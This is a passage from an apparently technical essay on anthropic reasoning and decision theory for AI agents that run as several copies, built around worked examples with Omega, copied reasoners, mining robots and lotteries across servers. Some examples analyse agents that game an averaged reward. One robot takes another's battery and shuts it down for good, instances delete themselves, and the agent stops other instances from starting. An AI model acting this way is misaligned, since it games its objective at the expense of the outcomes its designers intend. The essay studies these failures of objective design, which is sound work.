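Deletion makes the dispute more relevant to quantum suicide. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* describes a game in which a powerful being called Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to copy you, and later kills one of the copies. The post supposes that a Solomonoff reasoner starts with a probability of 1/2 of being uncopied and 1/4 of being each copy. After the killing, one person remains in either world, so the post raises the survivor's probability to 1/2. Omega offers these deals, with chocolate bars as the stakes:

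| Deal | Uncopied | Copy that survives | Copy that dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| After copying | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Before the killing | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| After the killing | −2 | +2.1 | – |
| Total | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

Each deal looks profitable at the time, but both copies lose if they accept all of them. The post takes this as a reason to prefer the philosopher's SIA to Solomonoff induction.

A commenter located the mistake in the last set of probabilities, 1/2 and 1/2. Surviving is ordinary evidence, which leaves weights of 1/2 and 1/4 for the two people who might still be there. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 2/3 and 1/3, so the third deal has an expected value of about −0.63 and the reasoner refuses it. Getting 1/2 and 1/2 requires moving the dead copy's weight to the survivor, which is the third premise of the quantum suicide argument applied to two copies in one world instead of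 two branches.

The commenter added that the dead copy remains part of the world's history, so a description still has to distinguish it from the survivor. The post's author answered that everyone might know in advance which copy Omega would spare. Another commenter pointed out that the future survivor would then be easy to describe even before the killing and should have had more weight from the start, so the reasoner's probabilities don't need to jump when the other copy dies.

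A designer can apply the same idea to averages by counting every instance that ever ran, including deleted ones. Deleting the tails instances then leaves the pooled average at 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by it. But the average still depends on how many instances start, and the agent could raise it to 0.5 by preventing eight of the tails instances from starting.

### One world with unequal rewards

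The 2011 discussion ended with a case in which several instances in one world follow the same policy, make different observations and receive different rewards. Suppose two mining robots run the same agent. The first has found a rich shaft and the second a poor one. The agent could choose among these policies:

| Policy | Rewards | Sum | Average over survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot works alone | 10 and 2 | 12 | 6 |
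| The first lends its drill to the second | 7 and 6 | 13 | 6.5 |
| The first takes the second's battery, which shuts it down for good | 11 | 11 | 11 |

An agent that sums reward lends the drill, while one that averages it over the survivors takes the battery. Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent, which considers only its best-off copy, would also take the battery. The robots' sensors and reward signals are the same whichever rule the designer intends.

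Reinforcement learning might break down here because AIXI's formula contains one reward for each step, and this world supplies two. Each robot can still learn from its own reward signal, but the signal no longer determines what the agent as a whole should pursue. Observing more rewards wouldn't help, because the designer chooses the rule for combining them, and the agent can't learn that choice by observing the mine.

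Giving the robots identical programs doesn't remove the disagreement either. Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country, right or wrong" but want different things because they live in different countries. If each robot's goal is "my reward", the first prefers to keep its drill and the second wants to borrow it.

Anthropic decision theory partly handles agents that are not identical. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, and calls it self-confirming if it would become true if both agents believed it. An agent that follows the theory adopts such a linking with any other agent that would do the same. The robots could cooperate through such a linking, but they would still have to agree how to divide the gains from lending the drill. Armstrong says that the theory is incomplete without an agreed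 method for doing this, and sets the problem aside.

### Utility over whole histories

The alternative is to define the goal by a utility for each complete world history, as UDT does, instead of by reward. Every history then has a value, even if it contains no instances of the agent, and the formula doesn't divide by the number of survivors.

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of tonnes of ore that reach the surface. It doesn't matter whether one robot or nine dug up the ore, and destroying a robot is bad if less ore arrives as a result. Armstrong calls such an agent non-indexical, because its goal serves a cause and doesn't refer to the agent. Wei Dai's prisoner treats his family's support in the same way.

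This avoids some questions about belief by moving them into the utility function. A critic on LessWrong complained that UDT mostly hides the problem of anthropic reasoning, and Wei Dai answered that he had already described it as converting anthropic problems into ethical ones. A commenter replied to Dai that some of these problems must have definite answers, because someone who went through many experiments with copying would observe some frequency of results. UDT can recommend a bet on those results without predicting that frequency. That may be good enough for a designer who needs an agent to act well, but it doesn't answer someone who wants to know what to expect.

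The designer also has to specify more than for a reward, which needs only a sensor that returns a number. This utility function needs a definition of ore that works in any history the agent considers possible, including histories with unfamiliar physics. The agent cannot observe the utility of the world it is in, so it has to infer it from its model of the world. If the model classifies gravel as ore, the agent may pursue gravel, and no reward signal will correct it.

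A utility that sums over instances can also become infinite if the number of instances has no limit. Armstrong notes that SIA already fails when the expected number of observers is infinite, while his own theory still works if utilities are bounded. With a bound, however, additional instances with the same reward must eventually count for less.

### An updateless agent that still deletes itself

UDT alone does not rule out quantum suicide. Although the agent never updates on having survived, its utility function can bring the rescaling back. Suppose there is only one possible world, with 100 servers that each run an instance of the agent. One instance wins a lottery and receives a reward of 1, and the others each receive 0.1. The utility of a history is the average reward of the instances still running at the end.

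If every instance keeps running, the utility is 0.109, as in the earlier lottery with the device off. If losing instances delete themselves before the reward arrives, the utility is 1, so a UDT agent chooses deletion. This happens because averaging over the survivors repeats the mistake that the agent's prior avoids. The prior gives the only world a probability of one under both policies, and that world meets the requirement of depending on the agent.

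An agent that conditions on surviving the whole run may plan to destroy itself after a loss and then refuse once it has lost, as in Nutz and Zhang's example. UDT removes this obstacle to self-destruction, because an instance that sees it has lost still follows the policy that was best in advance. It therefore deletes itself without needing an automatic device.

The same example works with branches in place of servers. If the agent's utility is the weighted average of reward over the surviving branches, it equals the survival-conditional value, and the agent chooses quantum suicide in its original form.

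In *MWI, copies and probability*, one participant asked another whether he wanted to maximise the fraction of his future selves who do well or the number who do. The first aim would allow him to selectively kill most of them so that nearly all the survivors live well. The other participant answered that he would experience such a scheme as a sizeable chance of dying. This answer corresponds to dividing total reward by the number of selves that would have existed without the killing. With a fixed denominator of 100 and a reward of zero for each deleted instance, the lottery is worth 0.109 if every instance keeps running and 0.01 if the losers delete themselves.
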